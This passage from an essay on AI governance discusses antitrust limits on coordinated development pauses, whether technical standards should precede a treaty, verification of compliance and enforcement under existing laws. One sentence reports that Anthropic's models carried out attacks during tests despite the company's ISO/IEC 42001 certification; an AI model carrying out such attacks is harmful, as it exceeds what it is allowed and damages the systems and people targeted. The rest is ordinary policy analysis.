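Standards committees have no general exemption from antitrust law. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote at its annual meeting against allowing plastic pipes. They won by four votes, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused them immunity from an antitrust claim. The case also shows how easily companies can control the outcome of a vote on a technical standard.

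The agreements that would slow a race most also carry the greatest legal risk. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous abilities, other developers should also pause some of their work. If the companies arranged this themselves, a customer or regulator could challenge it as an agreement not to compete. The challenge would be much weaker if a law required the pause, because the companies would only be obeying the law.

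American companies may lobby together for such a law, even one that would reduce competition. In June 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition to set rules and standards, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). OpenAI also wants an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown (Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*).

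Informal approval from a president does not protect companies from antitrust claims, so the six that signed the White House accord still have to be careful when they meet to set standards. The Defense Production Act offers more protection, because it lets the US government approve voluntary agreements for national defence and gives the participants a legal defence against such claims. But American approval would not bind European or Chinese competition authorities, so a worldwide pause would need either exemptions in several jurisdictions or a treaty that each state wrote into its own law.

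### Whether standards should come first

Supporters of starting with standards argue that governments cannot enforce what they cannot measure. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, expect near-term progress to come from non-binding agreements and shared norms, which could prepare the way for treaties. Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis point out that shared scientific understanding came before progress on climate change and biodiversity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticizes a proposed American framework for not stating the earlier steps on which its audits and severe-risk tests depend.

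The best evidence for combining treaties with standards is the Network's pilot, which showed that the institutes' methods differed. If a treaty signed that year had set a pass mark, those differences could have become a diplomatic dispute.

Others think a treaty is out of reach for now and want governments to prepare the tools for one. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the security firm Gladstone AI, calls a treaty a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. In *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, an interview with Shapira, he predicts that a deadly accident will push the two presidents, Trump and Xi, into an emergency deal to pause AI, and warns that the United States could not yet verify that China had complied. Fist and colleagues would fund verification technology now to keep such agreements possible. They are not certain that slowing AI would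 be worthwhile, so they favour steps that cost little if the danger never arrives.

People who want binding limits early reply that preparation can replace action. Miotti warns that monitoring may soon become impossible, which is one argument for acting quickly. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* also urges governments to agree on verifiable limits before the chance passes, though it would build them on existing frameworks and company commitments. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) objects to a government review that might not block any model, arguing that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight.

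Critics' strongest evidence that standards cause delay comes from Europe, where late standards helped to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Their evidence that standards give false assurance is weaker. Anthropic's models carried out attacks during tests even though the company held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but nobody has shown that the certificate made Anthropic less careful.

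Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, would not wait for treaties or standards. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he says that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on. He says the EU and the United States could enforce their existing laws now, including those against hacking, and threaten executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions. This would be quicker than a treaty but would do little about a Chinese developer that stayed out of both markets.

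The case for developing standards before a treaty is strongest for the pass marks that models must reach in tests, because a treaty that set one today would probably set the wrong one. The case is much weaker for duties that do not depend on a settled test, such as giving evaluators access, keeping computing logs and reporting break-ins. Governments could make those duties binding now and set a date after which developers must also pass the best test then available. The EU has adopted part of this approach, with binding duties for the largest models but no harmonised standard for testing them.
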